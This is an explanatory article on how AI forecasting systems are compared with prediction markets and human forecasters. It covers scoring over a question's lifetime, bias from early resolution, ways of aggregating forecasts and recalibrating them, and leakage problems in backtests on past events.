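In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten language models on 150 Kalshi markets after 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of each market's lifetime. The markets were split equally among politics, sport, economics, science and finance, and each had at least $5,000 of trading. Each model forecast every market at all five points, both with and without web search, which made 15,000 forecasts. The models were never given the market price.

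The table gives Brier skill scores with search for five of the models. A score above zero means the model beat the market price at that moment, and −1 means its Brier score was twice the market's.

| Model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
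| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

Four of the ten models beat the market when it opened, but all ten were far behind it just before it closed. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the change from opening to close is more useful than the scores themselves.

The models did not get worse as the deadline approached. A model's overall skill score is the average of its five checkpoint scores, weighted by the market's Brier score at each checkpoint. The ten overall scores therefore imply that the market's Brier score near the close was about a third of its score at the opening. Over that period, Claude's Brier score improved by about 30%, while the market's improved by about 70%. In Brier points, Claude's deficit at the end was about one and a half times its lead at the start, not five times as the skill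 scores seem to show.

Lee and colleagues also grouped the forecasts by how uncertain the market was. Seven of the ten models beat prices between 40% and 60%, where Claude scored +0.30. None beat prices below 10% or above 90%, where scores ran from −0.69 to −1.68. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, it won 81% of the time in the uncertain group and 20% in the near-certain group. The results for uncertainty and timing partly overlap, since prices tend to move towards 0% or 100% as a market nears its close.

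Search improved every model's overall skill score, by between 0.14 and 0.59. The average gain rose from 0.06 at the opening to 1.18 near the close, when the models' training data were oldest and the news often suggested the answer. After adjusting for the market's smaller errors near the close, the gain there was still about six times the gain at the opening.

But search made the score worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and checkpoint. Search helped all ten models on economics but only three on politics. GPT-5.2's politics score nearly matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell to −0.48 with search.

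The study gives no confidence intervals, and the five forecasts on each market are not independent. Its checkpoints are set at fractions of each market's lifetime rather than at fixed numbers of days before the close. The markets lasted from 2 to 337 days, so the halfway point could be one day before the close or more than five months before. The models answered after the markets had closed, so the results also depend on the search filter keeping out later news.

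Yang and colleagues found the same crossover in Prophet Arena, where models did better relative to the market when the outcome was far off than when it was close. Part of the reason in both studies may be that the market is easier to beat early on. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tested the effect of market length on accuracy with simulated traders. Lengthening a market from four days to two years made prices less accurate and cut participation from 74.9% to 16.9%. Paying interest on traders' positions removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy, so most of that loss came from the cost of tying up money.

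### Scoring one moment or a whole lifetime

Metaculus considers scoring at a single moment suitable for short events where everyone forecasts at once. On its main site, it introduced averaging scores over a question's lifetime in 2016 to reward people for forecasting early and being right for as long as possible (*New scoring system*, 2016). According to the announcement, the drawback is that a last-minute forecast has very little effect.

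Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and resolves Yes. A group of people forecasts 50% for the first 50 days, then updates to 90%. One bot forecasts 60% on the first day and never updates. Another bot makes its only forecast, 90%, with ten days left. The final column uses Metaculus' baseline score, which gives 0 for a 50% forecast and for any day without a forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score at opening | Brier score at close | Mean Brier score over days with a forecast | Lifetime baseline score (higher is better) |
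|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who update | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 42 |
| Bot that answers once, early | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 26 |
| Bot that answers once, late | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8 |

The early bot wins when the question opens, and the late bot ties with the people when it closes. If organizers average only the days when a forecaster had an active forecast, the late bot wins by a wide margin because it skipped the period when the question was hard. If they average over the question's whole lifetime and score missing days as zero, the people win.

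Bots can also gain an advantage by updating their forecasts. Three users made about half of the 9,230 updates on PredictionBook, whereas a developer can schedule a bot to answer again every morning. Under lifetime scoring, the bot would gain on anyone who forgets a question for a month.

In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) point out a flaw in another common method. Cultivate Labs, whose software runs Good Judgment Open, subtracts the median forecaster's daily score from each person's score and multiplies the result by the share of days on which that person took part. This rewards accurate people for starting early. But if a two-day question resolves Yes, someone who forecasts 25% on both days gets a penalty of 0.50, while someone who forecasts 25% only on the last day gets 0.25, despite having had more information.

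Their alternative gives later days more weight and counts a missing day as the worst possible forecast, which creates a different distortion. On the same question, a forecaster who skips the first day and says 100% on the second scores 0.83, where lower is better, while one who says 50% on both days scores 0.50. Most of the first forecaster's penalty is for being late, so a bot that answers once near the end would score poorly however accurate it was.

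### Questions that resolve early

A question like "Will this happen by 31 December?" can resolve Yes on any day up to the deadline, but usually cannot resolve No until then. An analyst who counts only the questions resolved so far will therefore overestimate how often such questions resolve Yes.

Lehmann (2025) showed this in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever he checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. He then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of Yes, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

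Subtracting the market's score does not solve the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each about an event like the minister's resignation that has a 30% chance of happening within a year, and the market's forecast for each is also 30%. After three months, about 85 have resolved Yes and none has resolved No. On those 85, the market's Brier score is 0.49, and a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.16. That forecaster seems to beat the market by 0.33, but will score 0.09 worse than the market once all the questions have resolved.

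The bias is reversed for questions that ask whether something will last. "Will the ceasefire hold until 31 December?" can resolve No early but Yes only at the deadline, so an early tally of such questions has too many No answers.

ForecastBench's market questions are open to this bias because each starts to count when it resolves, unlike its dataset questions, which have fixed dates. Some of a new system's first results will come from markets that were about to close anyway, which causes no bias, but others will come from events that happened sooner than expected. These early events could favor either AI systems or the superforecasters, depending on which group leans more towards Yes.

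Lehmann recommends scoring only questions whose scheduled deadline has passed, even if that means discarding known outcomes. Metaculus adjusts for the bias in its public track record. He argues that a better solution is to ask for the chance of the event in each period, so that analysts can score each period once it ends.

Early resolution can also distort what people forecast. Suppose an event has a 15% chance of happening at the end of the first month, a 15% chance at the end of the second, and a 70% chance of not happening. If the organizers average scores only over the time until resolution, the first month's forecast determines the whole score if the event happens at the end of that month, and half the score otherwise. A first-month forecast of 39% gives the best expected score, although the true chance is 30%. Metaculus prevents this by scoring each day between an early resolution and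 the scheduled close as zero and including those days in the average.

### Scoring questions that are still open

Karger and colleagues scored ForecastBench's open market questions against the crowd's latest forecast because crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. The resulting scores look too good, but the method also corrects the bias from early resolution.

After three months of the 1,000-question example, 915 questions are still open and nine months remain. A well-calibrated crowd would now forecast 23% on each of them. The table compares three ways of scoring two forecasters, one who said 30% at the start and one who said 60%.

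| Questions counted | Brier score for 30% | Brier score for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Only those resolved after three months | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| All, with open ones scored against the crowd | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| All, after the full year | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Scoring the open questions against the crowd ranks the two forecasters correctly and gives the right gap between them, 0.09, but the scores themselves are wrong because they omit most of the uncertainty in the events. A provisional score is therefore useful for comparing forecasters on the same questions at the same date, but comparing it with a score from resolved questions would be a serious mistake.

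The method depends on the crowd's accuracy. If two forecasters say *f* and *g*, the crowd says *c* and the true chance is *p*, the gap between their provisional scores is wrong by 2(*f* − *g*)(*c* − *p*) on average. Suppose the true chance is 30% and the crowd says 45%. A forecaster who also says 45% gets a perfect provisional score of 0, and one who correctly says 30% gets 0.0225. At resolution, the expected gap is the same size but favors the forecaster who said 30%. This error matters most when a model has copied the crowd's number and a superforecaster has departed from it for a good reason.

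The current leaderboard counts only resolved market questions. That rule stops copiers from gaining in this way, but early resolution can still bias the leaderboard.

### From short horizons to long ones

In July 2024, the superforecasters answered ForecastBench's dataset questions at eight horizons, and all but the three-, five- and ten-year forecasts have come due. The one-year forecasts probably account for about a fifth of the 521 dataset scores that Dominus counted, since the original paper had 422 without them. Good Judgment objects that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons.

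Karger and colleagues pooled the horizons in their main comparison, so we cannot tell from it whether the superforecasters' lead was larger at longer horizons. A separate comparison at each horizon would be more informative than one adjusted average, as long as the superforecasters and the AI systems each had enough questions at that horizon.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity for the leading system on dataset questions, but only at a week and a month ahead. This is weak evidence of parity at a year, because two forecasters can be indistinguishable on short-term questions and still differ on longer ones. On one-month questions in the resignation example, a forecaster who assumes twice the true rate scores only 0.0008 Brier points worse than one who knows the true rate. Detecting that gap with 80% probability would take about 1,100 independent questions. At twelve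 months the gap is 0.044, and 150 questions would be enough.

AI systems do not necessarily fall behind at longer range. In *TimeSeek*, they did best against the market early on, often weeks or months before the close. This is some evidence against a collapse at longer horizons, but the comparison was with prices rather than skilled people, and no market lasted a full year.

Short-term accuracy is also limited evidence about the quality of people's long-term forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report, found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Equal accuracy over three years does not show which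 group's forecasts for later decades are better.

The superforecasters' three-year ForecastBench forecasts come due in July 2027, but the only models with forecasts from the same time are the 17 from 2024. The Cassi entry from May 2026 will not have one-year results until May 2027 or three-year results until 2029.

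## Re-aggregating stored forecasts: individuals, panels and teams

After a contest ends, anyone with the individual forecasts can combine them in new ways, which can change the winner. In geopolitical forecasting trials in the 2010s, a prediction market beat the simple average of the probabilities people gave in polls, but it lost to polls of teams once researchers had weighted and adjusted the teams' forecasts. Comparisons between people and AI are also sensitive to how forecasts are combined, especially when a single model is measured against the median of a panel.

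### Why a group beats its typical member

Take again the three people who gave 60%, 80% and 95% to an event that happened. Their average Brier score, 0.068, is 0.021 worse than the 0.047 for their mean forecast of 78.3%, and that difference is the variance of the three forecasts. The same equation holds for any set of forecasts:

average Brier score of the members = Brier score of their mean forecast + variance of the forecasts.

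A variance cannot be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. It can easily score worse than the best member. The median forecast usually beats the members' average score too, but it can do worse. If three people say 10%, 10% and 100% and the event happens, their scores average 0.54 and their median scores 0.81.

Averaging repeated runs of one AI system also improves accuracy. Alur and colleagues ran their system ten times on each question from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. Picking one run at random for each question gave a Brier score of 0.1182, while the mean of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. In a second comparison, a random pick scored 0.1199, so the random choice of run can change a published score by almost half as much as averaging does. On their larger set of market questions, most of the improvement came from the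 first five runs.

How much a group gains depends on how similar its members' errors are. Let each forecaster's error be the difference between the forecast and the true probability. All forecasters share the same average error, called the bias. Their errors vary around it with variance *v*, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The sum of *n* errors then has a variance of *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρv*. Dividing by *n*² and adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average forecast:

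bias² + *v*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*).

This is the part of the Brier score that skill can reduce. The table assumes no bias and a *v* of 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 20 percentage points.

| Forecasts averaged | Error if *ρ* = 0.3 | Error if *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.036 |

With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten forecasters removes almost two-thirds of the error, and adding ninety more removes very little. Running one model many times is closer to a correlation of 0.9, because the runs share the same training data and tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging does not reduce bias, so if every forecaster is 10 percentage points too high, the error is 0.01 larger at every group size.

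### One model against a panel

By the formula, a median of superforecasters can have a lower expected error than a single model even when none of them is better than the model. Suppose the model is exactly as good as each member of a panel of eight. With *v* at 0.04 and *ρ* at 0.3, the model's expected error is 0.040 and the panel's is about 0.015, a difference of 0.025.

In ForecastBench's 2024 round, the superforecasters' median, taken over about eight forecasts per question, led the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.026. The typical individual superforecaster must have led Claude by less, unless the median was an unusually poor summary of the group. Averaging may not explain the whole lead, though, because a typical error of 20 points is probably too high for superforecasters, who could see market prices on half of the questions, and halving *v* would halve the advantage from averaging.

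By the same reasoning, a tie is more impressive for the model, because a single run that is as accurate as a panel's median forecast has probably beaten most of the panel's members. This is less true of the leading systems of 2026, such as Cassi's, because they already combine several forecasts before submitting one.

### Five rules, five answers

Five forecasters give probabilities of 60%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 99% for the same event. The table shows the combined forecast that each aggregation rule produces and its score (lower is better).

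| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.8% | 0.030 | 0.686 |
| Median | 85.0% | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 88.7% | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 97.3% | 0.001 | 0.946 |
| Mean weighted by record | 74.3% | 0.066 | 0.551 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% is odds of 4. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, converted back to a probability. It is sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the most confident forecaster said 99.9% instead of 99%, the geometric mean would rise from 88.7% to 92.6%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by only 0.2 points and the median would stay the same.

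Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. Take two people who start at 50%. Each then learns a different and unrelated fact that justifies 80%. Someone who knew both facts should multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and say 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. If they had both learned the same fact, 80% would be right. The general formula is

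ln(odds of the combined forecast) = *d* × average of ln(each forecaster's odds),

where *d* is 1 if everyone has the same evidence and 2 for the two people with separate facts. The table uses √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 and Alur and colleagues adopted. With these five forecasts, extremizing has a better expected Brier score than the plain mean only if the event's true chance is above 90%.

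The last rule in the table gives half the weight to the person who said 60%, on the assumption that this person has the best record, and splits the rest equally. Weighting by record works well when the records are long, but when they are short it mostly gives more weight to forecasters who were lucky.

If a team switched from the mean to the geometric mean of odds here, it would gain 7 head-to-head points if the event happened and lose 42 if it did not. The Pros' lead in the spring 2026 contest averaged 1.25 points per question, so a different rule could plausibly have changed which team won. Metaculus set its rule before the contest, which is more important than using the best possible rule.

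A language model can also combine the forecasts. When Alur and colleagues gave a model ten forecasts and asked it to reason to a final one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. Its reasoning showed that it gave outliers too much weight. A version that looked for disagreements, searched for facts to settle them, and changed the mean only when it was highly confident scored 0.1125. That improvement comes partly from the extra research, so the result doesn't test aggregation alone.

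### Twelve models and a human crowd

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of a model crowd with a human crowd, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, forecast 31 binary questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model answered every question three times soon after it opened, before anyone knew the outcome. The model crowd's forecast was the median of all the answers, and the human forecast was the tournament's median on about the same day.

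The model crowd had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether the crowds were equally accurate to within 0.081 Brier points, and they passed. But that margin is so generous that a constant 50% forecast would have fallen within it, scoring only 0.06 worse than the human crowd. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models equaled people, though it is good evidence that they had some forecasting skill.

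The human crowd on each question was also smaller than the study's total of 925 people, which includes everyone who made at least one forecast during the three months. The median was taken a day or two after a question opened, so it included only the people who had answered by then.

GPT-4 scored 0.15 by itself, better than both crowds, and the worst model scored 0.38. This is consistent with the rule about averages, which only requires the average to beat the typical member, since most of the 12 models scored worse than 0.20. The scores don't show that GPT-4 alone was the better choice, because somebody would have had to pick it before seeing them, and its lead over most of the other models was not statistically significant.

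The models also shared a bias towards Yes. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. Some of that difference could be chance, since there were only 31 questions, but adding more such models would not correct any real bias.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and asked them to reconsider. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better still, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Tiwari and colleagues later found the same pattern with market prices.

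### Fifteen models and an active market

Two years later, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found that crowds of models performed far worse than people. The study tested 15 models, none of which could search for news, on questions from the play-money prediction market Manifold with at least 75 traders each. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several small models that run on a personal computer.

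| | Schoenegger and colleagues | Douven |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12, three with internet access | 15, none with internet access |
| Questions in the human comparison | 31, all still open | 208, all resolved |
| Human forecast | Median of tournament volunteers soon after opening | Market price in August 2025 |
| Human Brier score | 0.19 | 0.132 |
| Model crowd's Brier score | 0.20 (median) | 0.266 (mean) |

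Douven argues that the two results do not conflict because they use different human baselines. The tournament median summarizes what generalists thought at one moment, while people in the market choose questions they know about, bet repeatedly, and react to news and to one another. This distinction is sound but less sharp than it looks, because tournament forecasters could also react to one another. When Schoenegger and colleagues recorded the crowd's forecasts, the forecasters could already see them on about half of the questions.

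The difference in baselines cannot explain the whole result, because the model crowd did badly even when it wasn't compared with humans. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the mean of the 15 models scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues' model crowd beat 50%, so either the questions or the way the models answered them must also have differed. Lack of news is a likely reason for the poor scores. The prompt also told the models to think briefly and allowed them only a short answer.

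In the comparison with the market, Douven also tries to give both sides the same information by using the last market price before a model's training data ended. For a model with data up to August 2025, about three-quarters of the 208 questions had already resolved by then, so their "matched" price was the closing price, often set when the outcome was almost clear to traders. The models may have read about some of those outcomes in training, which would help them, but not necessarily by as much as the late prices help the market.

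GPT-5.4 allows a cleaner comparison because its data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. It scored 0.347, still clearly worse than the market's 0.204 at that date. With so long left before resolution, though, the market did not beat a constant 50% forecast by much.

Douven also trained two aggregators on 160 earlier questions. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241 on the 94 later questions, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat each individual model. The regression tended to give the largest weights to models whose errors differed from the other models' errors, regardless of accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high probability from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast.

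Some of this gain probably came from avoiding extreme forecasts. One simple formula that Douven extracted from the neural network converts the difference between two models' forecasts to a probability. It scored 0.243, but it can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. Such a rule avoids the very bad scores that confident models get when they are wrong, and it will score near 0.25 even if its forecasts contain little information about the outcomes. But the trained aggregators did learn something, because they were noticeably better than chance at ranking events that happened above events that didn't, and the plain mean was not.

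Among the simple rules, the mean did best, followed by the median and then the geometric mean of odds. Extremizing would have made the forecasts even worse, since these models were already overconfident. Alur and colleagues' system was underconfident and gained from extremizing, so choosing a rule requires knowing how the forecasters tend to err.

### How many bots make a good team

In spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 against the Pro team, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone. Teams of four scored best, but the differences among these small teams were too small to distinguish from noise. Metaculus also tested larger teams. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, leveled off at around 50 bots, and stayed clearly worse than those of the small teams up to the full field of 173.

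The error formula explains the early gain, because when errors are correlated, most of the benefit comes from the first few members. The decline needs a second calculation, because the formula assumes equally good forecasters and the bots further down the ranking were worse.

If ten bots each have an error of 0.04, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts gives a team error of 0.015. Adding forty bots that each have an error of 0.09, with the same correlations, raises the team's error to 0.025. That is still lower than any single bot's error, but two-thirds higher than the ten-bot team's.

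Adding a weaker forecaster helps a small team more than a large one. With the same correlation, adding a second bot to a single good one improves the forecast if the second bot's error is below 0.085, about twice the first bot's. An eleventh bot improves a team of ten good ones only if its error is below 0.048, nearly as low as theirs. If the eleventh bot's errors were unrelated to the others', it could help even if it were several times worse than they are. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the tournament, included xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models.

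In this analysis, Metaculus varied the size of the bot team but always compared it with ten Pros. Scoring teams of one to ten Pros in the same way would show how much of the human score comes from combining forecasts. The Pros' curve would probably be flatter than the bots', since each Pro could already see the others' forecasts.

### Human teams and prediction polls

Working together changes people's forecasts as well as how they combine. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the University of Pennsylvania group that won the ACE tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events. Working in a team that shared information and discussed its reasons was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with probability training and traits such as open-mindedness. According to Medical Xpress (2015),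 teams did about 10% better than individuals working alone.

The project also put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that training, teamwork and this selection each improved calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Forecasting Tournaments* attributes the project's win over the simple crowd average to all three, plus better aggregation algorithms. A superforecaster team's score therefore reflects the combined effect of these methods and should not be read as one person's skill.

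Discussion can improve individual forecasts more than it improves the group's average. If it cuts each person's error from 0.04 to 0.03 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.5, a typical member's error falls by a quarter. The error of the average of ten members, however, rises slightly, from 0.015 to 0.017. In the Good Judgment Project's trials, the benefits of discussion seem to have outweighed the effect of higher correlation.

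In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to prediction polls, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. Random assignment makes this comparison of polls with markets unusually strong, because differences in who took part cannot easily explain the result.

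Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that team polls beat the market after three adjustments: less weight on older forecasts, more weight on people with good records, and recalibration. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* reports that the teams had up to 15 people. The polls' biggest advantage was early in long-running questions.

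Reducing the weight of old forecasts can have a large effect by itself. If three people said 40% a month ago and two say 80% today, the mean is 56%. Giving each old forecast a quarter of the weight of a new one raises it to 69%. A plain average of everyone's last forecast makes people look worse than sensible weighting would, which favors an AI system that answers afresh on the scoring date. A market price doesn't need this correction because it already reflects the latest trades.

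### Recalibrating one side or both

Platt scaling, the usual method of recalibration, multiplies the log of a forecast's odds by a coefficient and can also add a constant. With a coefficient of √3 and no constant, 60% becomes 67%, 80% becomes 92% and 95% becomes 99.4%. Moving from 80% to 92% improves the expected Brier score only if the events forecast at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time.

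Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, which improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, with p-values below 0.001. Superforecasters led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 in March 2026. These figures come from different questions and different bots, so one can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, but an adjustment of this size is large enough to decide a close contest.

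It does not help every bot. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, developers disagreed about whether such corrections were worthwhile. Some bots may already be well calibrated, and an overconfident one would need a coefficient below 1, which pulls its forecasts towards 50%.

The coefficient should be fitted to other questions, because fitting it to the questions being scored uses their answers. Alur and colleagues compared several ways of setting the coefficient for the mean of their ten runs.

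| Correction to the mean forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Platt scaling with the coefficient fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted to the other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |

Recalibration helped in every case, but fitting it to a different benchmark gave only about half the improvement.

A human panel may need recalibration as much as a model does. A model may hedge because of how its developers trained it, while a panel's median can be too close to 50% even when every member is perfectly calibrated, as with the two people who knew different facts. Alur and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison should correct both sides. They tried a range of coefficients on the superforecasters' forecasts, and the best was 1.72, so the superforecasters' median was considerably too cautious on these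 questions. The AI system with its fixed coefficient still scored better, although the two were statistically indistinguishable in the main comparison. At least one other backtest recalibrated only the model.

Whether to recalibrate both sides depends on what the comparison is for. Someone deciding which forecasts to buy should score them as delivered, including any recalibration that the supplier fixed in advance. A company selling a human panel's forecasts can apply the same formula at almost no cost. Someone asking whether people's or models' forecasts contain more information about outcomes should recalibrate both sides by the same method, with coefficients fitted separately for each side on earlier questions. Recalibrating only the model's forecasts here would credit the model with a step unrelated to the information in its forecasts.

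### Which pairing answers which question

| AI side | Human side | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Average score of individual people | Whether the model beats a typical member of the group |
| One model or system | Median of a panel | Whether the system could replace the panel |
| Median of several bots | Median of the same number of people | Which group produces the better combined forecast |
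| Recalibrated forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts | Which side has more useful information |
| People and AI combined | People alone | Whether AI improves on what people already produce |

Early Metaculus results show how much the answer can depend on which bots are compared with which human forecasts. After its Q4 2024 round, Metaculus reported that several bots were certainly better than the median forecaster on its site, but that the bot team did worse than the community prediction, though not significantly. The next quarter, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, a simple bot running OpenAI's o1 placed 25th in an open contest with 617 people, which put it in the top 5%. The community prediction from the same contest beat a team of the best bots on 27 questions.

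Researchers can use stored forecasts to make several of these comparisons without running a new contest. With eight human forecasts on a question, there are 56 possible groups of three. A researcher can score the median of each group, average the scores, and compare that average with the scores for medians of three bots or three runs of one model. Repeating this for every group size would separate the skill of the members from the benefit of combining their forecasts.

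Re-aggregating stored forecasts works best when people forecast independently, as ForecastBench's superforecasters did before their group stage. The Pros in Metaculus' contests did not forecast independently, so recombining their forecasts cannot recover what ten Pros working separately would have predicted.

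## Backtests on events that have already happened

In a backtest, researchers have an AI system forecast past events and try to restrict it to information from before the outcomes. Backtests are attractive mainly because they are fast. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a backtest of 1,907 questions that takes a few hours and costs about $2,000 per run. A live tournament takes several months to produce a few hundred results, and by then the news, the questions and the competing bots have all changed. With a backtest, developers can change one thing about a system and run it again on the same questions.

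People remember what happened, so the human scores in a backtest have to come from forecasts they made at the time. If traces of the outcome reach the AI system, a problem known as temporal leakage, only the AI's score improves. A system that would have a Brier score of 0.12 without leakage will score 0.114 if it finds the answers to 5% of the questions, and several of the leads in dispute are smaller than that 0.006 difference.

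### Questions that reveal their own answers

In 2021, somebody might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. Researchers running a backtest in 2025 could include this question because her death had settled it. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was No. A model that knows roughly when the test is taking place can work this out without knowing anything about her health. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this logical leakage.

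Some published datasets contain questions that can be answered just by knowing that they have already resolved. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved so early if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

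These percentages can understate the effect on scores, because an event that happens long before its deadline is often a surprise. If the crowd gave such events a 10% chance, its Brier score was 0.81 on each, while a model that deduced the answer would score 0. If 3.8% of questions were like this, they would improve the model's average score over the whole dataset by 0.031 relative to the crowd's. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model made such deductions. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

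Questions written after the fact can also give away their answers. Dai and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles, which mostly cover things that happened. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anybody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On Yes/No questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50%, the same method got only 55% and 59%, so questions that people wrote in advance seem to give away much less.

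### Search results from the future

Most backtests of systems that can search rely on a search engine's date filter or on a page's stated date. Neither is reliable, because pages change after publication. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January–September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

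Even a page that has never changed can leak information through its position in the search results, because today's search engines use later data to rank old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, a connection that few people would have made before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Articles that correctly predicted a war may also rank higher once the war has started. This leakage is harder to prove than a wrong date, and checking the dates does not remove it.

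In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date filters fail. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they set the filter to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then graded how much each page revealed about the answer. Its grades matched human grades on 76% of the 134 pages that people also graded, and most disagreements were small.

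| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly pointed to the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Leaks were more common for older questions. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change. Some pages revealed the answer by omission. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, the filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

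El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 of the 2025 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked most. Leaks would distort an ordinary backtest less, because a system has to find the leaking pages among many others. But if the same improvement applied to the 41% of questions with a leaking page, it would lower the average score by 0.055, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the best model in 2024.

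### What the model already knows

A date filter cannot remove what a model learned in training, so researchers choose events that happened after the model's stated training cutoff. Developers publish that date to tell users when the model's information becomes unreliable, but they do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing from after it.

Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it did not identify one. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave the date as 15 November. They note that this answer might have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting.

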